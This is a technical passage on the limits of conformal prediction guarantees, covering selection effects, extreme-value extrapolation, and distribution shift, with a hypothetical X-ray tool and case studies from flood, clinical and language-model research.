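A confidence of 90% means that at most 10% of all calibrations produce a threshold that breaks the limit. Among the systems that pass and go into use, the share that break it can exceed 10%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) gives an example where the difference is large.

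Uddin and colleagues studied a program that decides, for each input, whether a simple model can stand in for an accurate but expensive one. A failure is an input sent to the simple model on which that model's error exceeds the accurate model's by more than a set tolerance. They used about 300 calibration cases per dataset to find a threshold at which at most a share α of the inputs sent to the simple model would be failures, with δ = 0.1. If no threshold passed, the program sent no inputs to the simple model. They tried this on 35 datasets with six tolerances each, or 210 combinations, and used separate test data to check the combinations for which a threshold passed.

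| Permitted failure rate α | Certified combinations | Share with a test failure rate above α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Not reported | 36% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 66 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 82 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 112 | 7% |

The allowed rate of exceeding the limit was 10% in every row, but at α = 0.05 the rate among certified combinations was more than three times that. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to selection, because at a strict α few combinations have enough safe calibration cases to pass, and most of those that do are borderline. The table omits combinations in which the program redirected nothing, which the guarantee counts as successes. At α = 0.1, seven combinations exceeded the limit, which is 21% of the 34 certified ones but only 3% of all 210.

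This is similar to testing for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even when the test is good. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 900 exceed the permitted miss rate and 100 meet it. A procedure with δ = 0.1 may wrongly pass 90 of the 900. If it also passes 60 of the 100 good systems, then 90 of the 150 certified systems, or 60%, exceed the limit. Reducing α raises this percentage because fewer systems meet the limit and those that do are harder to certify.

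Selection is probably only part of the explanation. Uddin and colleagues start at the threshold that redirects the most inputs and try stricter ones until one passes. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which allows several tests without correcting for their number. But fixed-sequence testing must stop at the first threshold that fails. Their procedure continues past failures, which gives it many chances to pass by luck. The true chance of a wrong certificate may therefore be above 10% even before any selection.

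The test data are also limited. If the program redirects 60 test inputs and its true failure rate is 4%, the observed rate has about a 22% chance of being above 5%. With two other types of expensive model, the shares above the limit at α = 0.1 were 14% and 10%, so the 21% may be partly due to chance. The study doesn't separate these causes.

The selection effect can be extreme in conformal prediction. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise using the method to certify that a control system, such as a robot's, is safe. In their example, the score is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If the true share of unsafe cases is above the limit, every informative set breaks the limit, and the method achieves its stated confidence only by returning unbounded sets often enough.

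The X-ray tool would behave like this if it gave only a yes or no instead of a probability. Suppose it answers "no" for 0.6% of sick patients, slightly above the 0.5% limit, and 1,000 hospitals each calibrate it on 598 sick patients. In about 973 hospitals, at least one calibration patient gets a wrong "no", so the threshold rises to the maximum and every set contains "present". In the other 27, no calibration patient is missed, and the tool gives useful answers. The guarantee holds because only 2.7% of hospitals exceed the limit, but the tool is useful only in those hospitals.

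A single hospital can create the same problem if it calibrates five versions of the tool on the same calibration set and picks the one with the smallest prediction sets. This favours versions whose thresholds happen to be too low. With δ = 0.05 for each version, the chance that the chosen one exceeds the limit can be as high as 25%. The hospital should compare versions on other data, such as the training set, and calibrate only the one it chooses. If it must compare them on the calibration set, it can divide δ by five. At α = 0.005, this raises the minimum number of sick patients needed for calibration from 598 to 919.

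## Extrapolating when the calibration data run out

A hospital whose calibration set is too small for its α can often wait for more patients, but at α = 0.0001 the X-ray tool would have to wait 17 years, and a flood forecaster might wait centuries for enough large floods. The alternative is to assume that scores continue to become rarer beyond the largest calibration score in the same way as they do just below it.

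Pasche and colleagues built a method called extreme conformal prediction on this assumption. They first posted it in May 2025, and the journal *Extremes* published it online in April 2026. The method fits a curve to the largest calibration scores and takes the threshold from that curve. It therefore uses the sizes of those scores as well as their ranks, whereas the usual threshold depends only on ranks.

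### Fitting a curve to the largest scores

The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for floods and large insurance losses. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare its role to that of the normal distribution in the central limit theorem. Under weak conditions, which most well-known distributions meet, values above a high starting point roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution, much as averages of many observations roughly follow a normal distribution.

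Suppose a share p of the scores, for example the top 5%, lies above a starting point u. Among these scores, the share that exceeds u by more than x is approximately

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the unit for how far scores exceed u, and the shape ξ describes how quickly high scores become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very high scores remain fairly common. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), the exponential distribution. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

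The threshold has to leave a share α of all scores above it. Multiplying the formula by p, setting the result equal to α and solving for x gives

threshold = u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1).

With 1,000 calibration cases, a user might take the 95th percentile of the scores as u and fit σ and ξ to the 50 scores above it. The table shows how far the threshold lies above u, in units of σ.

| Shape ξ | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage | 99.99% coverage |
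|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 27.5 |

Shapes of 0.1 and 0.4 give similar thresholds at 99%, where there are still about ten scores to check them against. At 99.99%, the threshold is 8.6 units above u with a shape of 0.1 and 27.5 units above with a shape of 0.4. If the user assumes 0.1 and the truth is 0.4, the miss rate is 0.12% instead of 0.01%, or 12 times the intended rate. The opposite mistake makes misses almost impossible but puts the threshold more than three times as far above u as it needs to be.

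Fifty scores are too few to determine which shape is correct. The standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above u. For an estimate of 0.1 and k = 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, the full range of shapes in the table. With 10,000 calibration cases and k = 500, the interval narrows to between 0 and 0.2.

A lower starting point would supply more scores, but the approximation may be worse. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, warn that it can be poor even for normally distributed data if the starting point is around the 90th percentile.

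### Why the method uses the upper end of a confidence interval

Using the threshold from the best-fitting curve is risky at very small error levels. The table below assumes that the true shape is zero and that the user fits the curve to the top 5% of scores. It gives the error ratio when the estimated shape is one standard error too low and the scale is adjusted to keep the average excess over u the same. About one calibration in six is at least this bad.

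| Error level α | Cases the rank rule needs | Error ratio with 1,000 cases | Error ratio with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.00001 | 99,999 | 18 | 3.1 |

Estimates that are too high do not offset those that are too low, because a high estimate can only lower the error ratio from 1 towards 0, while a low one can multiply it many times over. A threshold from the best-fitting curve therefore tends to miss too often on average, even when the tail follows the model.

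Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold. They divide the error level into two parts, α₁ and α₂, that satisfy

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α.

The first part, α₁, is the share of scores that may lie above the ideal threshold. The second, α₂, is the allowed chance that the upper confidence limit falls below that threshold. The limit is at or above the threshold with probability at least 1 − α₂, and coverage is then at least 1 − α₁. Average coverage is therefore at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), even if coverage is zero whenever the limit is too low.

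For α = 0.001, an even split makes α₁ and α₂ 0.0005 each. The user then needs a 99.95% confidence limit for the score that only 0.05% of cases exceed. An uneven split doesn't avoid such extreme confidence levels, because α₂ can't exceed α. At α = 0.00001, the confidence level has to be at least 99.999%. Statisticians mostly use levels of around 95%, and the usual approximations are less trustworthy at much higher levels.

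The rule is also conservative, so the resulting sets may be larger than necessary. When the confidence limit is too low, it is usually only slightly too low, and coverage falls somewhat short instead of dropping to zero.

If the tail model is right, the same calculation also bounds the miss rate of the one threshold in use, which is at most α₁ with confidence 1 − α₂. A user who needs only this guarantee, with 95% confidence, can set α₁ to the full permitted miss rate and use an ordinary 95% limit, which gives a lower threshold and smaller sets.

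### Simulations and flood forecasts

Pasche and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and error levels from 0.001 to 0.00001. In the easiest setting, with 10,000 cases and an error level of 0.001, about ten scores are expected to fall beyond the correct threshold. In the hardest, with 1,000 cases and an error level of 0.00001, the expected number is 0.01, so the curve has to extend to a score a hundred times rarer than the rarest one the calibration set can be expected to contain.

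Some versions of the method fell short of the target coverage. In the hardest case, numerical failures occurred in up to 85% of runs. These failures matter as much as coverage, because a user whose fit fails has no threshold and must use the unbounded set. Even good coverage in the runs that worked would be only partly reassuring, since calibration sets that allow a fit may differ from those that don't. A program should therefore report a failed fit and return an unbounded set rather than substitute the largest score.

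The simulations have the advantage of a known true distribution. Pasche and colleagues also applied the methods to real flood forecasts for the river at Bern in Switzerland. At moderately extreme levels, the classical method still gave finite intervals but made the coverage of the forecasts worse. At the two highest levels, its intervals were unbounded, while extreme conformal prediction still gave finite ones.

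The result at moderate levels may have been poor partly because only a few days determined the classical threshold. River flow on one day also resembles the flow on the day before, so there are fewer independent cases than days. A fitted curve uses more of the high scores and depends less on any single one, so it can be useful even when there are still enough calibration data for the rank rule to work.

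The flood data could hardly confirm the coverage at the highest level, because only 1.4 misses were expected there in the whole test period. Even if the true miss rate had been three times the permitted rate, the test would have had a 21% chance of producing two misses or fewer, assuming independent days. Coelho (2026) proves in *Comparing tail forecasts* that the effective sample size for choosing between two forecasting methods is the number of misses, however many days the test lasts.

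Coelho also found that when misses are scarce, the Diebold–Mariano test, a common significance test, tends to favour the narrower of two intervals, whichever forecast is better. This happens because the narrower interval always scores better on days without a miss. In 250-day tests of financial risk forecasts for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results in favour of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favour of the more cautious model. Anyone comparing extreme conformal prediction with a rival on a short test record could likewise choose an interval that is too narrow.

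### What the user gives up

Extreme conformal prediction replaces the rank rule's guarantee, which holds at any sample size, with one that depends on a model of the tail. Engelke and colleagues describe its coverage as asymptotic and subject to certain assumptions. This means coverage approaches the target as the data grow, but there is no firm bound on how far it could fall short with, say, 1,000 cases.

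Any finite threshold at such a small α needs some assumption of this kind. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves a related result about estimation. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably learn the probability that a new value exceeds the sample maximum, if accuracy means relative error, which the error ratio measures.

The tail model is plausible when the highest scores are more extreme versions of the scores just below them, but it fails when they have a different cause. Suppose that in 1% of sick patients the heart hides the condition on the X-ray, and the tool gives these patients much higher scores than any others. There is a 30% chance that the 120 calibration patients include none of them. The fitted curve may then look perfect and set a threshold that misses exactly 0.5% of the other patients, but the tool would also miss every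 patient whose condition is hidden, so the true miss rate would be about 1.5%.

The confidence limit allows only for chance in the sample and assumes that the curve has the right form. According to *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022), to stay valid over a broad family of distributions, an interval must also allow for the worst bias that departures from the ideal tail could cause. The user has to set a limit on those departures in advance.

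*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) assumes only a general geometric shape for the tail instead of a Pareto curve, and takes the worst case among all distributions that have this shape and fit the data. This weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but planning for the worst case tends to give a higher threshold.

### Clinical measurements

Extrapolation is most promising for continuous measurements that can rise far above their usual range, such as enzyme levels in the blood. If a model predicts the measurement, the score can be the amount by which the true value exceeds the prediction, and these scores need not cluster at a maximum.

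*Extreme value modelling of laboratory safety data from clinical studies* (Southworth and Heffernan, 2012) analyses ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is damaged, in a drug trial with about 160 patients at each of four doses. The analysis resembles extreme conformal prediction. It predicts each patient's ALT during treatment from the level before treatment, then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest prediction errors, with a shape that depends on the dose.

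For the highest dose, the fitted model implies that about one patient in 400 would have an ALT level above 20 times the upper limit of normal. Severe liver problems such as hepatitis are known to occur in about one in 500 patients at that dose. These are different events, so the agreement only roughly supports the model, but simply counting cases among 160 patients could not have shown a risk this small. The model also shows the weakness of extrapolation, because its 90% interval for the ALT level that one patient in 1,000 would exceed includes values that probably no patient could reach before falling ill, stopping the drug or dying.

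Extrapolating from a laboratory measurement depends on how the laboratory records high values. If the machine reports everything above 1,000 as "over 1,000", the data don't show how values are distributed above that level. A misplaced decimal point is also more harmful than under the rank rule. An absurdly high score takes up only one rank under that rule, however high it is, but in a fitted curve its size can raise the estimated shape parameter and move the threshold a long way.

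### Bounded and tied classifier scores

The X-ray tool's score for "present" is 1 minus the model's probability for the condition, so it cannot exceed 1. A threshold of 1 therefore puts "present" in every set. We need to know how far below 1 the threshold can be, and small differences in the threshold have large effects.

Suppose 24 of the 120 sick patients score above 0.90, and their scores exceed 0.90 by 0.025 on average. For α = 0.005, the curve has to extend from the top 20% of scores to the top 0.5%. The table shows the threshold for four shapes, each with the scale that matches the 0.025 average.

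| Shape ξ | Threshold | When the tool can rule out the condition |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.967 | Probability below 3.3% |
| −0.2 | 0.978 | Probability below 2.2% |
| 0 | 0.992 | Probability below 0.8% |
| 0.15 | Above 1 | Never |

If the best estimate of the shape is −0.2, its standard error with 24 scores is about 0.16, so the data are compatible with almost any row of the table. The method also requires a confidence level of at least 99.5%, which would raise the shape to roughly 0.2 and leave the hospital with the unbounded set again.

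It could rule out the last row by requiring the curve to end at exactly 1. The same average would then give a threshold of 0.971. It could instead convert the probabilities to log-odds, which have no maximum, and fit the curve to those. This choice would make no difference under the rank rule, but it can change an extrapolated threshold, and the 120 patients offer little basis for making it.

A fitted curve can also end too early. With a shape of −0.4, the curve in the example ends at 0.9875 and gives higher scores zero probability, although the tool can produce them. *permApprox* (2026) addresses this problem in the calculation of very small p-values, where an observed value beyond the end of the fitted curve gets a probability of exactly zero. It forces the curve to end beyond the observed value. A hospital cannot copy this directly, because it doesn't know how high future patients' scores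 will be.

Ties cause a separate problem, because the generalised Pareto distribution is continuous and does not allow for repeated values. Many classifiers produce ties by reporting rounded probabilities or by giving many patients a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. Hitz and colleagues measured the effect in 500 simulations. In each, they drew 8,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution, rounded them down to whole numbers, and used the roughly 700 highest to estimate the probability of exceeding the 99.99% point (the true value is 0.01%).

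| Data | Model | Average estimate | 90% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | Generalised Pareto | 0.010% | 87% |
| Rounded | Generalised Pareto, shifted by half a unit | 0.004% | 20% |
| Rounded | Generalised Pareto, not shifted | 0.793% | 83% |
| Rounded | Discrete version | 0.010% | 86% |

The half-unit shift is a standard correction for rounded data, but here it made the event look two and a half times rarer than it was. Without the shift, the estimate was about 80 times too high, and the intervals contained the true value only because they were extremely wide. The unshifted fit also matched the data better by the usual measure, so a user who compared the two would have chosen it.

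The discrete version of the distribution worked almost as well on rounded data as the ordinary one did on exact data. But Hitz and colleagues developed it for values with no upper limit, such as word counts, and left negative shape parameters for future work, so it needs adapting for classifier scores, which stop at 1. It is better to obtain the model's unrounded output. If the model itself produces the ties, and more than 0.5% of sick patients share the highest possible score, fitting a curve won't help, because only a threshold at the maximum covers enough of them.

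For the X-ray tool, waiting seven weeks for additional sick patients is better than extrapolating, because the average guarantee then requires no assumption about the tail.

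## Allowing for differences between calibration and use

Suppose the hospital has calibrated its X-ray tool on 199 patients, the 120 it already had and 79 newly diagnosed ones. The guarantee covers new patients only if they are exchangeable with those 199. A new scanner, a second site, a different mix of patients or the passing of time can break this condition.

### How a change breaks the guarantee

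The counting argument holds only if the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose a new scanner produces grainier images, which lower the tool's confidence in the condition when it is present. Sick patients then tend to have higher scores than the calibration patients had, and their scores exceed the threshold more often than α allows, even though the sets look the same as before.

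Statisticians classify such changes by what stays the same. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same X-ray still have the same chance of being ill. In a label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, but sick patients look the same as before. The scanner example is neither, because the same patient now gets a different score.

A pure label shift, in which only the frequency of each outcome changes, does not affect the X-ray tool's miss rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage for each outcome separately implies coverage under any such shift. But the frequency of a disease seldom changes alone. If the hospital started screening people who seem healthy, the sick patients it found would be at an earlier stage, when the condition is harder to see.

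Mehrtens and colleagues showed the effects of two of these changes using microscope slides of lymph nodes from five clinics. They trained networks on image patches from three of the clinics to recognise tumour tissue, then calibrated on 1,000 patches. Coverage was on target for new patches from those three clinics but not for patches from the other two. It also missed the target when they resampled the original test data to change the share of tumour patches. This failure is easy to overlook because every image still came from a familiar clinic. They had used one threshold for patches with and without tumour, and coverage differed between the two groups, so changing the share of each changed the overall coverage.

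The same problem affects methods that limit an average loss. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) examined tools that trace blood vessels in retinal photographs, using three public collections. Exchangeability failed between collections, with serious consequences for safety. The collections differed in both camera and population, so a hospital that changes only its camera might see a smaller effect.

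### Two bounds on the damage

How far the miss rate can rise depends on what the hospital is willing to assume about the change.

One bound uses the total variation distance d between the old and new score distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A miss is such an event, because it means that the score of the true answer is above the threshold. Its probability can therefore rise by at most d:

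new miss rate ≤ α + d.

The other bound limits how much more common any kind of case can become. Suppose no kind becomes more than Γ times as common, and the tool scores each kind as it did before. The cases it misses can then become at most Γ times as common too:

new miss rate ≤ Γα.

In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) credits Park and colleagues with a calibration method based on this second bound. The table compares the bounds for d = 0.02 and Γ = 3.

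| Error level α | Highest miss rate if d = 0.02 | Error ratio | Highest miss rate if Γ = 3 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.2 | 30% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 3 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 5 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 21 | 0.3% | 3 |

A distance of 0.02 hardly matters at α = 0.1. At α = 0.001, it allows up to 21 times the target number of misses, because a few unfamiliar cases can outnumber the misses the target allows. The second bound limits the error ratio to Γ at every α.

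The bounds cover different kinds of change. Suppose a fault in the new scanner hides the condition in 2% of sick patients, and the tool misses all of them. If it still misses 0.5% of the others, its overall miss rate is 2.49%, almost equal to the first bound. The hospital would miss 15 patients a year instead of three. No finite Γ covers this case, because images with that fault did not exist at calibration.

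Now suppose the scanner stays the same, but portable X-rays, taken at the bedside, rise from 10% to 30% of sick patients' X-rays. They are three times as common as before, so Γ is 3 and the miss rate is at most 1.5%, which it reaches if all the misses are among portable X-rays. The total variation distance could be as high as 0.2, which would permit a miss rate of 20.5%. The second bound is therefore far more useful when the mix of familiar cases changes.

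The hospital can use either bound to set a safety margin. With the first, it calibrates at α − d. If d is 0.002, it calibrates at 0.003 and needs 333 sick patients instead of 199. If d is 0.005 or more, no margin is large enough. With the second, it calibrates at α/Γ and needs at least Γ/α − 1 sick patients, which is 599 for Γ = 3.

The difficulty is knowing d or Γ. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the total variation distance impractical unless both probability densities are known. Even ruling out one simple kind of change takes many cases. To be 95% confident that a recognisable fault affects fewer than 0.5% of sick patients, the hospital would have to examine 598 sick patients on the new scanner without finding the fault, which is three times as many as it needs to recalibrate.

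Γ is easier to estimate for broad categories such as portable X-rays, but it applies to every kind of case, including narrow ones. If the extra portable X-rays come mainly from intensive care, intensive care patients may have become ten times as common. Pournaderi warns that the largest ratio found in a sample is not a proven maximum.

When the data change greatly after calibration, both bounds may be of no help. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative score distributions and is never larger than d. In the worst-hit tasks this distance was between 0.68 and 0.96. Since d was at least as large, the first bound allows almost any miss rate.

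Both bounds also apply to the miss rate averaged over calibrations, not to the one threshold the hospital uses. Even without a shift, that threshold has a 14% chance of a miss rate more than twice the target. If a shift triples every miss rate, the chance rises to 51%.

### A strict target that exposes a shift

A study of pancreatic cancer shows that the same prediction sets can meet one target and miss another. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish two tumour subtypes by their gene activity. They trained and calibrated it on 140 tumours from one collection and tested it on 150 from another. They compared four conformal methods: split conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each subtype, a reweighted version of it, CV+ (which calibrates by cross-validation) and conformal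 risk control.

| Method | Coverage, 80% target | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target | Average set size, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 0.99 |
| Reweighted | 82.0% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 0.99 |
| CV+ | 70.7% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 0.95 |
| Conformal risk control | 84.7% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 1.00 |

The article's text reports that all four methods met the 80% target, but its detailed results show that CV+ did not. At the 95% target, none of the four exceeded about 85%.

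When every set contains exactly one answer, coverage equals the model's accuracy. At the 95% target, conformal risk control gave one answer for every tumour, and 85.3% of those answers were right, so coverage could not go higher unless it returned both subtypes for some tumours. An accuracy of 85% is enough for an 80% target, but it means about three times the errors permitted at 95%. If the sets had stayed the same at α = 0.005, there would have been about 30 times the permitted errors.

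Yasar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the change of collection. For split conformal prediction, the small calibration set is another likely cause. It had only 21 tumours, nine of one subtype and 12 of the other, while α = 0.05 requires at least 19 of each. With so few, the rank rule would have put both subtypes in every prediction set. The article instead describes using the ordinary quantile, apparently without the "+ 1" correction. Even without any shift, setting each subtype's threshold at its largest calibration score would have given average coverage of only 90% for the first subtype and 92% for the second.

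The result for conformal risk control is better evidence of a shift. This method used all 21 tumours and the correct rank, so its coverage should have averaged 95.5%. Without a shift, the chance that its threshold would give coverage of 85.3% or less is only about 4%. Yasar and colleagues also repeated the test with 70 calibration tumours from the original collection. Split conformal prediction reached 93.3% coverage at the 95% target, but only 82.0% at the 90% target and 76.7% at the 80% target. A shift probably contributed to the low coverage, but the study cannot show how much.

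The shift may also be partly in the labels. Yasar and colleagues assigned each tumour a subtype by comparing it with the other tumours in its collection, so the same tumour could have received different labels in the two collections.

### A strict target that hides a shift

A stricter target can also keep a shift from showing in the coverage figures. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four small open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then tested the models after showing them other models' answers, which all gave the same wrong option. The questions were unchanged, but the models often gave the right option a much lower probability.

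| Target coverage | Coverage when answering alone | Coverage with wrong peers | Error ratio with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 73.9% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 86.4% | 2.7 |
| 99% | About 100% | About 100% | About 0 |

Between the first two targets, the shortfall fell from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the error ratio hardly changed. At 99% the problem seemed to have gone, although the models were still just as easily misled. Hu and Su explain that the threshold was so high that the sets contained nearly every option.

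At the 90% target, an option already needed a probability of only about 0.04% to be included. The threshold had to be this low because the models gave some right answers almost no probability even when answering alone, and most of those answers had to be included. For a combined predictor that averaged the four models, sets under pressure contained an average of 2.4 of the four options at the 90% target and 3.3 at 95%.

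Llama's results show the same masking at a single target. Hu and Su set one threshold for all four models, and the other three raised it. Llama therefore seemed immune to pressure, with 99.3% coverage at the 90% target. With its own threshold, Llama's coverage under pressure fell to about 72%.

A small α can therefore expose a shift or hide it, depending on how much the prediction sets include. The cancer classifier kept giving single answers, so its errors counted against an ever stricter target. The language models' sets included almost every possible answer, so they rarely left out the correct one. A hospital that sees no misses after changing its scanner should check how often the tool still returns {absent}. If it almost never does, the lack of misses is not evidence that the tool works with the new scanner. Coverage of nearly 100% at a 99% target, which the language models had even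 when answering alone, is itself a warning sign.

### Results averaged over several hospitals

A manufacturer's average results across many hospitals are not enough to show that its tool will work at the next one, because an average can hide low coverage in some groups of patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, evaluates predictions of death in intensive care on GOSSIS, a collection of records from many hospitals, with a 90% coverage target. Overall coverage was 90%, but it was only 82% in a group of patients with few missing measurements.

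They divide such a shortfall into two parts. The first arises because the group's scores already differed from everyone else's in the calibration data, and the second because the group's own scores changed between the calibration hospitals and the new ones. Separate thresholds remove only the first part. The second is an additive term like d, so it matters most when α is small.

In a longer version of this study, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) used data from 106,488 patients at 82 hospitals, again calibrating at some hospitals and testing at others. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as urine output. For each model, they recorded how far coverage was from 90% in the worse of the two groups. With logistic regression, the separate thresholds reduced this gap from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points when all the test hospitals were combined, but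 by only about 0.5 points on average within individual hospitals. With XGBoost, the average gap within hospitals grew slightly, though this could be due to chance.

Much of the discrepancy for logistic regression arises because high coverage at one hospital offsets low coverage at another. You et al. give an example with two hospitals and two groups. At the first hospital, one group has 80% coverage and the other has 100%, and at the second hospital these figures are reversed. Each group has exactly 90% coverage overall, so the combined figures show no problem.

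This can easily happen with the X-ray tool's 0.5% limit. If five of six equal-sized hospitals miss nobody and the sixth misses 3% of its sick patients, the combined miss rate is 0.5%, although the sixth has an error ratio of 6. A buyer should ask for the misses, the number of sick patients and the share of {absent} results at each hospital. Even then, most hospitals will have too few sick patients to draw a firm conclusion about a 0.5% rate.

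The combined figures can also hide a failure in one group, which can happen even without a shift. With XGBoost and separate thresholds for the measurement groups, 89.5% of all sets included the true outcome, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a set that included death. Calibrating by both outcome and predicted risk raised the share for patients who died to 90.8%, but 64% of all patients then got a set with both outcomes.

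### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the hospital knows how its mix of patients has changed, it can weight each calibration case by how common that kind of case is now, divided by how common it was in the calibration data. In the portable X-ray example, each portable image gets a weight of 30/10 = 3, and each other image gets 70/90, or about 0.78. The threshold is then the lowest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's own weight, as if that patient's score were infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this restores the average guarantee if the weights are correct.

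The new patient's weight replaces the 1 in n + 1, so the threshold is finite only if that weight is at most a share α of the total. Otherwise the set is unbounded. Suppose the hospital has 400 sick patients for calibration, about twice the usual minimum for α = 0.005, and 40 of them had portable X-rays. The calibration weights add up to 40 × 3 + 360 × 0.78, or about 400. A new patient with a portable X-ray has 3/403 of the total weight, or 0.74%, which exceeds 0.5%, so the tool must return an unbounded set for every such patient. For other patients the share is 0.19%, and the threshold is finite.

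To get a finite threshold for everyone, the hospital needs a total weight of 3 × 199 = 597, which takes about 597 sick patients. Calibrating at α/3 takes almost the same number, 599, but reweighting can give smaller sets to patients whose X-rays have become less common.

More generally, n reweighted cases can carry as little information as n/Γ ordinary ones. Pournaderi gives the example of a group that grows from 0.05% to 1% of patients, so its members get a weight of about 21. One earlier method keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight, which here leaves only about 5% of them. The selection is also random, so two analysts with the same data can get different thresholds.

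Pournaderi proves that the loss can be smaller if the hospital keeps every case and uses the weighted threshold. The effective number of cases is then the actual number divided by roughly the average weight among the share α of new patients with the highest weights. At α = 0.05, that share includes the whole group and many ordinary patients, and their average weight is 5.2, so 10,000 calibration cases would be equivalent to about 1,900 instead of 480.

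This advantage disappears at very small error levels. At α = 0.005, the 0.5% of patients with the highest weights all belong to the group, so their average weight is 21 and the 10,000 cases are again equivalent to about 480. Allowing for differences also increases the number of cases needed for a guarantee about the one threshold in use. With 95% confidence, α = 0.005 and Γ = 3, calibrating at α/Γ requires 1,796 sick patients instead of 598.

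When the weights are estimated, the bound is additive again. Pournaderi shows that the miss rate can then rise by up to Δ, the largest gap between the cumulative score distribution of the real new patients and that of the population the estimated weights describe. A Δ of 0.005 would be negligible at α = 0.1, but it could double the X-ray tool's miss rate. Only errors related to the scores contribute to Δ, so it can be much smaller than the overall error in the weights. However, the hospital cannot measure Δ from the calibration cases and estimated weights alone.

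Reweighting made no difference to the cancer classifier at the 95% target. Yasar and colleagues estimated the weights by training a second model to tell the two collections apart, then capped the largest 5% of them. Capping makes the threshold more stable but reduces the correction for the tumours that most need it.

Weights do not help if the patients are the same but the tool scores them differently. In Hu and Su's experiment the questions did not change, so every weight was 1 and the threshold stayed the same. A hospital that replaces its scanner has the same problem if it calculates weights from age, sex and ward. Weights also cannot help with kinds of cases that are missing from the calibration data, because there is nothing to reweight.

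### Recalibrating on local cases

The alternative is to keep the model and set a new threshold with cases collected after the change. This works for any kind of shift, including a new scanner, because the hospital does not have to know what has changed. The new calibration cases only have to be exchangeable with the patients who come after them.

The table compares the options for the X-ray tool at α = 0.005. The second and third rows assume that no kind of case has become more than three times as common.

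| Approach | Minimum number of sick patients | When the X-rays were taken | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold | 199 | Before the change | The scores of sick patients have not changed |
| Calibrate at α/3 | 599 | Before the change | The tool scores each kind of case as before |
| Reweight | About 597 | Before the change | The same, and the weights are correct |
| Recalibrate | 199 | After the change | Later patients resemble these |

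Recalibration needs the fewest cases, but they all have to be new. The hospital would need four months to collect 199 cases, and a smaller site with 150 sick patients a year would need 16 months. In the meantime, the tool would have to return {present, absent} for everyone, and radiologists would read every X-ray within the hour.

The hospital can keep its old calibration cases while it waits. If the threshold is the largest score, adding old cases cannot lower it. With 100 new sick patients, the average miss rate is therefore at most 1/101, or about 1%, however much the scanner has changed the scores. That is still twice the limit, but the bound falls with each new sick patient. This does not hold for a lower-ranked threshold, because many old cases with low scores can pull it down.

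Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at the two new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 local image patches, but they warn that doing this for every site could be very burdensome. If the patches were independent, 1,000 would be one more than the minimum for α = 0.001. However, the collection had only 50 slides from five clinics, so the patches probably came from about 20 slides. For a guarantee about patches from a new slide, the number of slides matters more than the number of patches.

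Recalibration also tends to enlarge the sets. Yasar and colleagues recalibrated split conformal prediction on 37 tumours from the second collection and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Coverage rose to 98.4% at the 95% target, but the method did not give exactly one answer for 61% of tumours, which would then need expert review. At the 80% target, coverage was 89.3% and only 7% needed review. Conformal risk control was almost useless at the 95% target because it sent 96% of tumours to review.

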